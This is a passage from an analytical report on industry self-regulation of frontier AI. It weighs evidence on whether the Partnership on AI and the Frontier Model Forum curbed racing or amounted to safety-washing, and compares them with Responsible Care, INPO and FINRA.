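Shared tests could also reduce the time and money a company needs to match a rival's safeguards. Suppose a company would need six months and $5 million to write its own test of whether a model can help with dangerous work on viruses. If it can use the questions that the Forum's research fund helped pay for, it might run the test in a week. The company would then lose less time by being careful, an example of what Askell and colleagues called low exposure.

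But safeguards also spread without a joint body. Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Nine weeks later, OpenAI started a pilot with four such groups. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Between Anthropic's promise and OpenAI's pilot, the White House accord encouraged similar steps, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government, to Anthropic or to its own accidents.

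Amodei offers a different explanation for why companies copy one another, which is that they compete for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies become much more interested in a practice once a few recruits have mentioned it. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, because it makes Anthropic's commercial success look good for safety. But competition for staff is a plausible reason to match a rival, and companies can respond to it without meeting.

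### How far does the evidence go?

The best argument that these bodies did not reduce the pressure to race is that every change of pace had a more obvious cause. ChatGPT set off the race of 2023, the Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to pause, and export controls took Anthropic's models offline. Companies that wanted to cooperate approached each other directly or went through the government, and three of the Forum's founders began to plan another organisation when they wanted common standards with more force behind them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described the industry in September 2026 as still in "an outright race to win market share".

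If a conversation at the Forum had ever delayed an important model, somebody would probably have mentioned it by now. The Forum works in confidence, so it might have other successes that outsiders can't see, but a delay to a major release is hard to hide, and companies like to take credit for one. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicised their own pauses, and journalists found eight people willing to talk about OpenAI's shorter tests.

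A company could hide a repaired jailbreak more easily than a changed release date, because it could receive a warning through the Forum and fix its model without telling anyone. The lack of public examples is therefore fairly good evidence that the Forum did not change when its members released models, but poor evidence about whether it improved those models' safeguards. The Partnership on AI never had a confidential channel for frontier developers, so hidden successes of either kind are less likely there.

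## Why did critics call these bodies weak, or a form of safety-washing?

Critics of the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum have made three main charges: the bodies have no power over their members, companies dominate them, and companies use them to keep governments from regulating AI. One charge can be true of a body even if the others are not. For example, an organisation may be too weak to change anything even if the people running it are sincere, and one that companies control may still do useful work.

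Only the charge about regulation depends on motive. Critics who make it often use the term "safety-washing", which means presenting an activity as a contribution to safety when it mainly protects a company's reputation or wards off regulation. In the Partnership's early years, critics were more likely to say "ethics-washing", because the arguments were mostly about bias, policing and surveillance.

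### Did the Partnership change its members?

Access Now, an international digital-rights group, joined the Partnership on AI in 2019 and resigned in October 2020. It was already wary of voluntary principles when it joined, writing that ethics could only be a first step and had to come with binding safeguards.

In its resignation letter, Access Now told the Partnership's leaders that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". It also said the Partnership had not got companies to consult campaign groups systematically. The letter was polite, and Access Now said it had learned from its conversations with other members.

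The group also left because it wanted a ban on facial recognition and similar technologies that allow mass surveillance, and it could see that the Partnership would never call for one. No statement on the issue could have satisfied every member, because Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, while the American Civil Liberties Union was campaigning for bans.

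Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied in VentureBeat that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years and that changing an industry takes time. She said companies had already made some "incremental choices" because they took part, and mentioned Facebook's and Microsoft's work on the deepfake detection challenge. She also said companies had changed how they handled fairness and transparency, but declined to name the companies. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect, and was not always in the best position to take a stance.

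This was a fair answer in 2020, since two years is a short time, but outsiders can't check an improvement at an unnamed company. That June, Amazon and Microsoft had also shown that they could act quickly by suspending sales of facial recognition to US police during nationwide protests. Public anger seems to have brought about the suspensions within weeks, and the Partnership had not tried to secure them.

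The search company Baidu, the Partnership's only Chinese member, left the same year. Knight (2020), in *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*, reported that Baidu cited the cost of membership and recent financial pressures. Baidu said it still shared the Partnership's vision, and Lyons said the company hoped to return in 2021.

Cost is a slightly odd reason for Baidu to leave. The Partnership had projected revenue of $8.1 million and had 23 company members, so even if those companies had supplied all of the revenue, they would have paid an average of about $350,000 each. Baidu took in that much roughly every 12 minutes in 2019. Knight noted that the departure came as relations between the US and China were worsening, and that Washington had tightened trade restrictions on other Chinese AI firms, though not on Baidu. Nobody has shown that politics was the reason, and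 a company that is cutting costs may drop any membership it doesn't value much.

Baidu's exit illustrates the charge of weakness, since the Partnership lost its only link to a Chinese developer and the official reason was a small bill. The exit isn't evidence either way about ethics-washing, because Baidu didn't complain about that. The Forum is also open to the charge of weakness, since it has published no way of punishing a member.

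### Who is in control?

Rodrigo Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, a member of the Partnership on AI, and then attacked the whole field of AI ethics in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019). Ochigame quotes an internal email in which a colleague wrote that no non-profit had "any power" in the Partnership. The colleague thought that organizations like MIT and the ACLU mainly lent it legitimacy.

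This is not literally true, since non-profits held half the seats on the Partnership on AI's board and by October 2020 made up more than half of its 100-odd members. But the board sets the Partnership's strategy and has no say over what Google sells. A company can also be associated with a report without being bound by it. In its study of pretrial risk tools, for example, the Partnership stated that the text was not the official position of any particular member.

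The Partnership also rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, VentureBeat noted. If a campaign group and Microsoft had disagreed over a paragraph, readers would not know whose view had prevailed.

The Partnership's choice of research subjects is perhaps better evidence. In the month that Access Now left, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, all members of the Partnership, were monopolies and that AI had helped them grow. Lyons told VentureBeat that the organisation had produced no research on AI's part in concentrating power in technology companies. It did have a project on the related but more comfortable subject of sharing AI's economic gains more widely.

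Companies control the Forum by design, since its six members fund it and fill its board. Whether that is a problem depends on what the Forum is for. AI safety researchers have discussed online whether it deserves their support, and some could not tell. They wanted to know how many people it employs, whom those people answer to, and whether the research fund would have existed without it. They also pointed out that the full text of the information-sharing agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot see how anyone would enforce it.

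The Forum's annual report answers some of those questions but omits the number of people who work there. Several doubters hoped the Forum would succeed, because a private channel might let companies share safety research that their lawyers would never allow them to publish.

The Frontier Model Forum makes much the same argument for confidentiality, and adds that it keeps jailbreaks away from attackers. There is a similar case for its narrow scope, because the developers of the most capable models know things about severe risks that nobody else does. Six companies that also discussed job losses and copyright would probably get less done on biological weapons.

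These reasons justify keeping a jailbreak secret, but not withholding a headcount or going without the advisory board that the founders promised in 2023. Advisers can sign confidentiality agreements, as outside testers of unreleased models already do. The missing board is the strongest reason to doubt the Forum's independence, because the companies could easily have set one up.

### Ochigame's argument about regulation

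Ochigame's main claim was that talk of "ethical AI" served a lobbying strategy. The argument starts from three things a government can do about a technology:

1. It can pass no law and leave companies to follow voluntary principles.
2. It can pass a moderate law that requires technical adjustments, such as tests for bias, which do little harm to profits.
3. It can restrict the technology severely or ban it.

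Companies like having no law or a mild one, and dislike bans. Ochigame argued that a debate about how to make facial recognition fair leaves out whether the police should have it at all. By 2019, San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley in California and Somerville in Massachusetts had passed strict bans, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law with tests for bias. Large companies may prefer a mild law to none, because they can afford the specialists needed to comply and smaller rivals can't.

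The example that involved the Partnership most directly was S.B. 10, the California bill that prompted its work on pretrial detention. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to help with a statement to the state's Judicial Council, and wrote that they saw "room to impact this legislation". Ochigame and three colleagues objected. Their research had led them to oppose the tools altogether, and they thought the draft treated bias as a technical fault that better data could fix. They urged Joichi Ito, the lab's director, to take the lab out of the Partnership. Ito complained privately that the Partnership weakened the lab's objections, but the lab stayed.

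Ochigame also described a meeting in January 2019 at which Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing". Both said they had started with nobler intentions. Neither responded to The Intercept's requests for comment.

The Partnership answered that it informed policymakers and did not lobby them, as Lyons had told Congress in 2018. An overwhelming majority of the experts it consulted for a report it went on to publish agreed that existing tools were not ready to help decide whom to detain, and VentureBeat later summarised the report as opposition to the tools. The report is a better defence than that answer, because a body meant to protect the sale of algorithms would be very unlikely to write it.

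Ochigame had anticipated that defence. None of the Partnership's big companies sold pretrial tools, so criticising those tools did not threaten their business, whereas Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft all had an interest in facial recognition. The Partnership later declined to take a position on facial recognition. The report also did not reject pretrial tools entirely. Peter Eckersley, the Partnership's research director, told Fortune (2019) that members did not oppose all use of such software in criminal justice. He said it could, for example, identify defendants who might miss a hearing because they had no car, so that the court could offer them a lift.

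The contrast between pretrial tools and facial recognition fits Ochigame's theory well, but it also fits the more ordinary explanation that a body needing broad agreement writes about what its members can agree on. Two cases are too few to choose between them. Ochigame was also not a neutral observer, having volunteered with a group that campaigns to abolish prisons, and selected the emails. But the account is first-hand and includes evidence of what people in the Partnership said in private, which outsiders almost never get.

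### The Forum as a shield against regulation

Critics were quicker to suspect the Forum. On the day it launched in July 2023, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington who studies language models, told the Financial Times that "the regulation needs to come externally", from a government that represents the people. PYMNTS's *Big Tech's 'Frontier Model Forum' Tackles 'Responsible AI'* reported her comments and noted that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had earlier criticized the companies' pledge to regulate themselves.

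Bender also objected that fear of machines taking over distracts people from data theft, surveillance and insecure work. Only part of this complaint about priorities still holds. The harms Bender listed are real, and the Forum does almost nothing about them. But AI models that can break into well-defended computer systems are now an actual problem too.

Mark Fagan, who teaches at Harvard's Kennedy School and has written a book on lobbying, took a more relaxed view in an interview with Confino. Fagan assumes that nobody who lobbies a policymaker is an altruist. In Fagan's view, companies bring knowledge that officials lack, and officials, who have the power to make rules, are responsible for keeping the companies' advice from becoming undue influence. That division of responsibility seems right, but Fagan also said that regulators "will always be behind" the industry in what they know. Officials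 who depend on companies to explain the technology will find it hard to notice when the explanation is self-serving.

If the companies hoped the Forum would keep binding rules away, it has not worked for long. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals in the US Congress by early December 2026. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The White House has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Still, these proposals came more than three years after the Forum's launch, and a delay is worth a lot to a company in a fast-growing market. There is no good evidence that the Forum caused the delay, and Congress is slow to act on most issues.

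### What members did while the bodies stayed out

Neither body regards itself as a lobbyist. Their members certainly lobby, and some of them have worked against binding safety rules.

The clearest case was SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety plans against catastrophic harm. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its author, arguing that such rules should be federal. Google and Meta opposed it too. Anthropic, after winning amendments, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it that September. These four companies were all members of the Forum, and because they were split, the Forum could hardly have lobbied for a common position.

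The criticism has continued. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said in December 2025 that US AI companies "continue lobbying against binding safety standards", The American Bazaar reported. Tegmark campaigns for such standards. The following summer, the experts who graded companies for the institute found that public statements by OpenAI and Google DeepMind leaders did not match the companies' stance on legislation. They did not criticize Anthropic for this.

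Political donations are harder to attribute to AI companies. Leading the Future, a campaign fund set up in 2025 to discourage AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) names Brockman, not OpenAI, as the donor. By October 2026 the fund was in trouble and had received no new donations in the latest quarter, while funds that support AI safety had become a major force in the elections.

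A suspicious reader could see a division of labour in which a company sends its policy staff to a respectable safety body and its lobbyists to the state capital. Members then give up nothing when the body promises not to lobby. This description fits some members much better than others. The division could also arise without anyone planning it, because large companies often have departments with different goals.

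### Did companies keep their White House promises?

A more direct test for safety-washing is whether companies did what they said they would. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked this for the eight commitments of 2023 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* By 2025, 16 companies had made these commitments: the original 15 and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

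The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws, which meant 480 judgements across the companies. Two researchers scored each one separately, agreed on about three quarters, and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Forum took the top six places, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

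The Forum's apparently good result mostly reflects who its members are. Its entry conditions already favour companies with safety procedures, and the White House wrote the commitments with frontier developers in mind. Several of the other companies build few models of their own. The four founders scored between 73% and 83%, while Amazon and Meta, which had joined seven months before the cut-off, scored 67% each. Longer membership may have helped, or the founders may have been keener on safety to begin with.

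The results on sharing information bear most closely on the joint bodies.

| What a company had to show | Companies that did |
|---|---|
| It belonged to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| It shared information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Its forum shared information on risks | 7 of 16 |
| It shared non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 |

Every company passed the first test by joining a consortium run by a US government institute. Joining is easy, and even a company that did not take its promise seriously would do it. The seven that passed the test on sharing information about risks did so largely because they were in the Forum, although its members did not sign their sharing agreement until three months after the cut-off. So Wang and colleagues were, if anything, generous. They also gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works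 with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

In other ways the scores may be too harsh. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero for protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. But a company might guard its weights well and say little about it in public, and apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof. A low score can therefore mean that a company broke its promise or only that it published little about its work.

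The study cannot establish what companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but a company that wants customers does this anyway. PYMNTS reported in 2023 that, according to observers, many of the promised practices were already in place at the companies. A promise to continue an existing practice may well be safety-washing. The researchers recommended that companies be required in future to report what they changed.

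### The safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, on topics such as testing, published frameworks, whistleblower protection and plans for controlling very advanced AI. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June, and five companies also answered its questionnaire. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators.

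| Company | Grade | Score (highest possible 4.3) | In the Forum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The four Forum members that the index graded average 2.07, and the best of them gets only a C+. The other five companies average 0.64. The index did not grade Amazon or Microsoft, which are also members. As with the White House commitments, the Forum's entry conditions could explain much of the difference between members and non-members.

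The grades have an obvious source of bias. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several of the graders share its worries. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that release their models openly and let customers add their own controls. The institute also concedes that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves and has to assume it is true, so the grades are too high if companies exaggerate.

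The graders' most damaging finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. One grader thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". All four companies belong to the Forum, but its membership conditions did not stop them from weakening the most demanding part of their frameworks.

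One grader accused the companies, though not the Forum, of safety-washing. The grader argued that developers define dangerous capabilities narrowly and then advertise their products as safer than the alternatives, even though the products differ only marginally on the largest risks.

But the index was published before the best evidence on the other side appeared. In July the institute complained that the companies supported a pause only if their rivals stopped at the same time, and that none had offered to go first. The next month, OpenAI announced that it was pausing frontier training, without any agreement from its rivals to do the same.

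### A small fund next to large budgets

Critics also target the AI Safety Fund, the Forum's research fund of a little over $10 million, part of which came from philanthropists. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported spending about $45 billion on research and development in 2023, the year the fund began. At that rate, Alphabet spent roughly as much as the whole fund every two hours.

The comparison is striking but a little unfair, because most of Alphabet's research has nothing to do with AI safety. It would be fairer to compare the fund with what the members spend on their own safety research, but that figure doesn't seem to be public. The safety index credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with substantial records of safety research, so the joint fund may be small only because they prefer to do the work in-house.

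*The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that companies have an incentive to favour safety solutions that also improve their finances. A company has more reason to pay for research into making a chatbot follow instructions more reliably than for research into whether it should be building the next model.

### Telling safety-washing from weakness

Much of the evidence critics cite barely helps distinguish a cynical body from a sincere but weak one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks the two are equally likely and expects 90% of each to have small budgets. Learning that the Forum has a small budget should not change that person's mind. But if 60% of cynical bodies and only 20% of sincere but weak ones would quietly drop a promised advisory board, learning that the board never appeared should raise the probability of cynicism from 50% to 75%.

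Useful evidence of sincerity comes from things that cynical and sincere people would do differently. Voluntary principles, a lack of inspectors and slow progress are weak evidence because both kinds of people would produce them. Four other kinds of evidence would be more useful.

- **Private statements about motive.** For the Partnership there is Ochigame's account, in which the founders meant well and the project drifted. For the Forum there is nothing comparable in public.
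- **Costs that a member accepted because of the body.** OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted real costs when they slowed training in 2026, which is hard to square with pure public relations. But neither pause is known to have come from the Forum.
- **Willingness to let outsiders look.** The Partnership gave non-profits half its board, whereas the Forum still has no outside advisers.
- **Lobbying that matches the public message.** Anthropic's support for SB 1047 roughly matched what it said about risk. OpenAI's opposition fits less well, though a company can sincerely want regulation and dislike a particular bill.

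On this evidence, the Partnership looks like a sincere effort that was too weak to change its largest members much but improved their reputations. The Forum is harder to judge. Its members clearly do some real safety work, and its published papers are more technical than public relations would require. But it has chosen to be more secretive than it needs to be, as one would expect if reputation mattered more than results.

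The companies' motives may matter less to a legislator than to a historian. Wang and colleagues warn that a voluntary promise can create the illusion of action where nothing has changed. A sincere promise can do this as well as a cynical one. If members of Congress in 2023 thought the companies were handling the problem, the delay to regulation was the same whatever the companies intended.

The most direct evidence about motive could come from *Buist v. Anthropic*, the subscribers' lawsuit over an alleged slowdown. If the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs will be able to demand internal messages about why the companies wanted to cooperate and what they expected to gain.

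## What do stronger self-regulators have that these bodies lacked?

A self-regulatory organisation writes rules for the companies in an industry and can inspect and punish them, often under a government agency. The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum are much weaker, since neither sends inspectors or issues fines. The US chemical industry tried a similarly weak programme in the 1990s, and its members cut pollution no faster than other companies. American nuclear operators and stockbrokers answer to bodies that send inspectors, can make failure expensive, and have the backing of a federal regulator. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now want a body like the stockbrokers', though so far without a federal regulator behind it.

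### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share of people with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

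The codes covered what companies should do but not what they should achieve. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose its own target and could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress each year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Frontier safety frameworks have a similar weakness, because each AI company sets its own thresholds.

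In 2000, King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used reports that factories must send to the US Environmental Protection Agency about their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large companies that owned about a third of the plants. The method worked roughly like this:

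1. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it is, based on the size of spill that a company must report. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so 5,000 pounds of the alcohol counted the same as one pound of arsenic.
2. They estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit that year.
3. They compared this estimate with what the plant actually emitted.
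4. They checked whether members' plants improved faster from year to year than other companies' plants.

Suppose a plant emits 130 weighted units in a year when a plant like it would normally emit 100. The next year, the normal amount falls to 90 and the plant emits 120. It has cut its pollution, but only by as much as the normal amount fell, so it is still 30 units worse than normal.

King and Lenox found that members started out dirtier than comparable companies and did not improve any faster. In some of their models, members improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant in a stricter model that could detect an effect only among companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme failed to speed up its members' progress, but weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

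The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same decade, so a member could truthfully advertise a big improvement even though companies outside the programme were doing at least as well. AI companies' safety records could be misread in the same way unless someone compares them with what the companies would have done anyway.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) reached a harsher conclusion using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It tried to correct for the kind of company that chooses to join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year at the time.

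King and Lenox suggest that a safety programme can make pollution worse by acting as a "smoke screen". If every member displays the same logo, outsiders find it harder to tell clean companies from dirty ones. A dirty company can then join to escape public pressure and make less effort. Economists call these problems adverse selection and moral hazard. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) adds free riding, in which a company benefits from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it.

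The programme seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership made accidents less likely. This makes sense if an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Advice and shared experience may be enough when a company already wants to avoid the harm.

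Responsible Care also helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the others after the industry set up the programme. A programme that protects reputations without reducing pollution is close to what critics of the AI bodies mean by safety-washing, even if the people running it are sincere.

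### Did outside certification help?

The chemical industry eventually took the criticism seriously. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King's article for the Tuck School of Business, says the industry changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside checks and designed a way to discipline companies that didn't comply. King thought these changes had started to work. From 2005, every member had to have an outside certifier.

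Later studies were less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that, on average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) looked at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

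One possible reason is that the certifiers were checking companies' management procedures rather than their pollution. By 2002 the programme had replaced its old codes with a "modernized management system", according to a spokesman quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). A company can have excellent procedures for managing pollution and still pollute a lot. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that an AI company had fully followed its own safety framework, even if the framework allowed it to release a dangerous model.

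Responsible Care still exists, and nearly 1,200 plants undergo outside audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). Even with that many plants audited, the research on certification is a reason to ask what the auditors measure and what happens to a plant that fails.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also began with a disaster. US electricity companies set it up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to raise safety standards at all their nuclear plants. A federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), already existed and still inspects plants. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, as saying that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

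INPO describes its methods in a chapter it wrote for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Together with Claims Journal (2010), the chapter gives a fairly clear picture of what happens to a badly run plant:

1. A team visits about every two years. The larger reviews have usually involved 18 to 25 experts, who also watch the plant's operators deal with simulated emergencies.
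2. INPO scores the plant from 1 to 5, and the company's chief executive hears the results in person.
3. Chief executives from across the industry must attend a meeting about the evaluations, where those with poor plants have to explain themselves to their peers.
4. If the company still doesn't improve, INPO can take the problem to its board of directors and finally suspend its membership.

Few executives want to admit to their peers that their plant is the worst in the country. But the Forum's board is mostly policy and public affairs staff, who have less reason to be embarrassed by their company's failings and less power to fix them.

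Insurance adds a financial penalty. INPO gives its evaluation reports to the industry's collective insurer, and slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank, list a plant's rating among the things that affect its insurance. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. Federal law also makes operators share the cost of a very large accident at any plant, so each company has a financial interest in how carefully the others behave.

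INPO can also turn to the regulator, the NRC. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the company hasn't reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. King and Lenox quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

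INPO has stricter rules than the Forum for sharing information about dangers. Plants must report accidents and near misses, the most urgent within six business days. INPO analyses the reports and sends lessons to the whole industry. Members must act on the recommendations in the two most serious kinds of alert, and inspectors check that they have at the next visit. Like the Forum, INPO keeps much of this information confidential and doesn't want members to use it to gain a competitive advantage. But Forum members don't have to act on a warning about a jailbreak, and no one checks whether they do.

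INPO has an annual budget of about $110 million, while the Forum's revenue in 2025 was $3 million. INPO has a staff of roughly 375, including experts on loan from member companies, and expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

Nuclear reactors have become more reliable, running about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by the late 2000s. Executives give INPO much of the credit, but the NRC's rules and the shock of the accident must have contributed too. Safety also saves nuclear companies money. An INPO executive told Camacho that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. An AI company that delays a model to test it may lose customers without saving any money.

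King and Lenox also point out that government regulation limited competition between electricity companies when INPO started, so the companies could share their best safety methods without helping a rival take their customers. The leading AI companies are few too, but they compete fiercely.

INPO did not start with this much authority. According to the CSIS slides, some members challenged it in its first five years, and senior executives then reviewed it and gave it more. The Forum is only three years old and could develop the same way. But INPO was inspecting plants almost from the beginning, while the Forum has announced no plans for inspections.

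A voluntary body can work very well for companies that remember the accident and still fail to attract newer ones, and even INPO now has this problem. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, although membership is voluntary. But Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was "too early" to commit. Meanwhile, the NRC planned to cut its own inspections, partly because it trusted the industry's safety culture.

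### Why brokers have to join FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees US brokerage firms, avoids that problem because the law generally requires firms that trade securities for the public to join. Brokers could once choose direct supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, instead of joining FINRA's predecessor. Congress removed that option in 1983.

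FINRA examines its members, fines them, and can expel a firm or ban an individual from the business. In June 2021 it ordered the online broker Robinhood to pay about $70 million, a $57 million fine plus compensation for customers. FINRA found that Robinhood had given customers false information and that its systems had failed when many customers wanted to trade. A ban is probably a stronger deterrent than most fines, because a banned broker has to find another career.

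The SEC supervises FINRA in turn. It approves FINRA's rules and inspects the organisation. Members that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. FINRA's board must also have more public members than industry members.

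Federal supervision can also protect a self-regulator from antitrust law. Without the SEC, the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions would have looked like ordinary price-fixing. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the commissions because Congress had given the SEC power over them.

FINRA still misses fraud. Allen Stanford's brokerage firm was a member while it sold customers billions of dollars of fraudulent certificates of deposit, and a review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that FINRA's staff had missed chances to investigate. Compulsory membership and real penalties do little good when inspectors don't understand what they are inspecting, and AI models are harder to understand than certificates of deposit.

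### What makes companies comply?

King's article for Tuck lists three things that effective programmes tend to have: direct penalties, impartial checks, and a forum where members can revise the rules. In slides for Stanford's CISAC, a research centre on international security, former INPO head James Ellis credits INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives, an exclusive focus on safety, industry support, accountability and independence. The table combines the most easily checked conditions from both lists with two that INPO and FINRA share, near-universal membership and a regulator that can step in if needed.

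| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | FINRA | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies can't easily stay outside** | No | Yes, for existing plants | Yes, by law | No | No |
| **The rules are clear enough to fail** | No | Yes | Yes | No | Not yet |
| **Somebody else checks the member's conduct** | No | Yes | Yes | No | At most on joining |
| **Failure costs the member something** | Hardly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
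| **A government agency can step in** | Not to enforce the codes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Members can revise the rules together** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last condition is the only one the Partnership and the Forum clearly meet, and Responsible Care met it too. The Forum gets "not yet" for its rules because its scale for rating jailbreaks could become a standard that a company can fail, but the first version is preliminary and voluntary.

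Three industries are too few to establish which of these conditions matters most. But the payoff tables used to explain racing pressure suggest that checks and penalties are both needed. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company gains one point by rushing, whatever its rival does. Suppose an inspector catches a rushed release with probability *q*, imposes a penalty worth *F* points, and never punishes a careful company by mistake. The company then does better by being careful if *q* × *F* is greater than 1.

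| Chance of being caught | Penalty needed to make care pay |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 1 point |
| 50% | More than 2 points |
| 10% | More than 10 points |
| 0% | No penalty is large enough |

If the penalty is zero, even a perfect inspector makes no difference to these payoffs. That may partly explain why certification achieved so little in the chemical industry. A company doesn't need to trust its rivals if it knows they face the same inspector, since being careful is then its best choice even if a rival rushes.

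The penalty also has to be large by the industry's standards. Robinhood's record fine would have covered about 11 hours of Alphabet's research and development spending in 2023. An AI self-regulator would probably need a different kind of penalty, such as keeping a model off the market or making it uninsurable.

King and Lenox propose that "informed outsiders" do the checking, because a trade association has trouble punishing its own members and most outsiders don't know enough. INPO solves this partly by borrowing engineers from one company to inspect another, with the NRC as the outsider. AI companies might hesitate to let a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model. Independent groups such as METR, which OpenAI recently let work inside the company, are closer to the informed outsiders King and Lenox describe, but they can't yet punish anyone.

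### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

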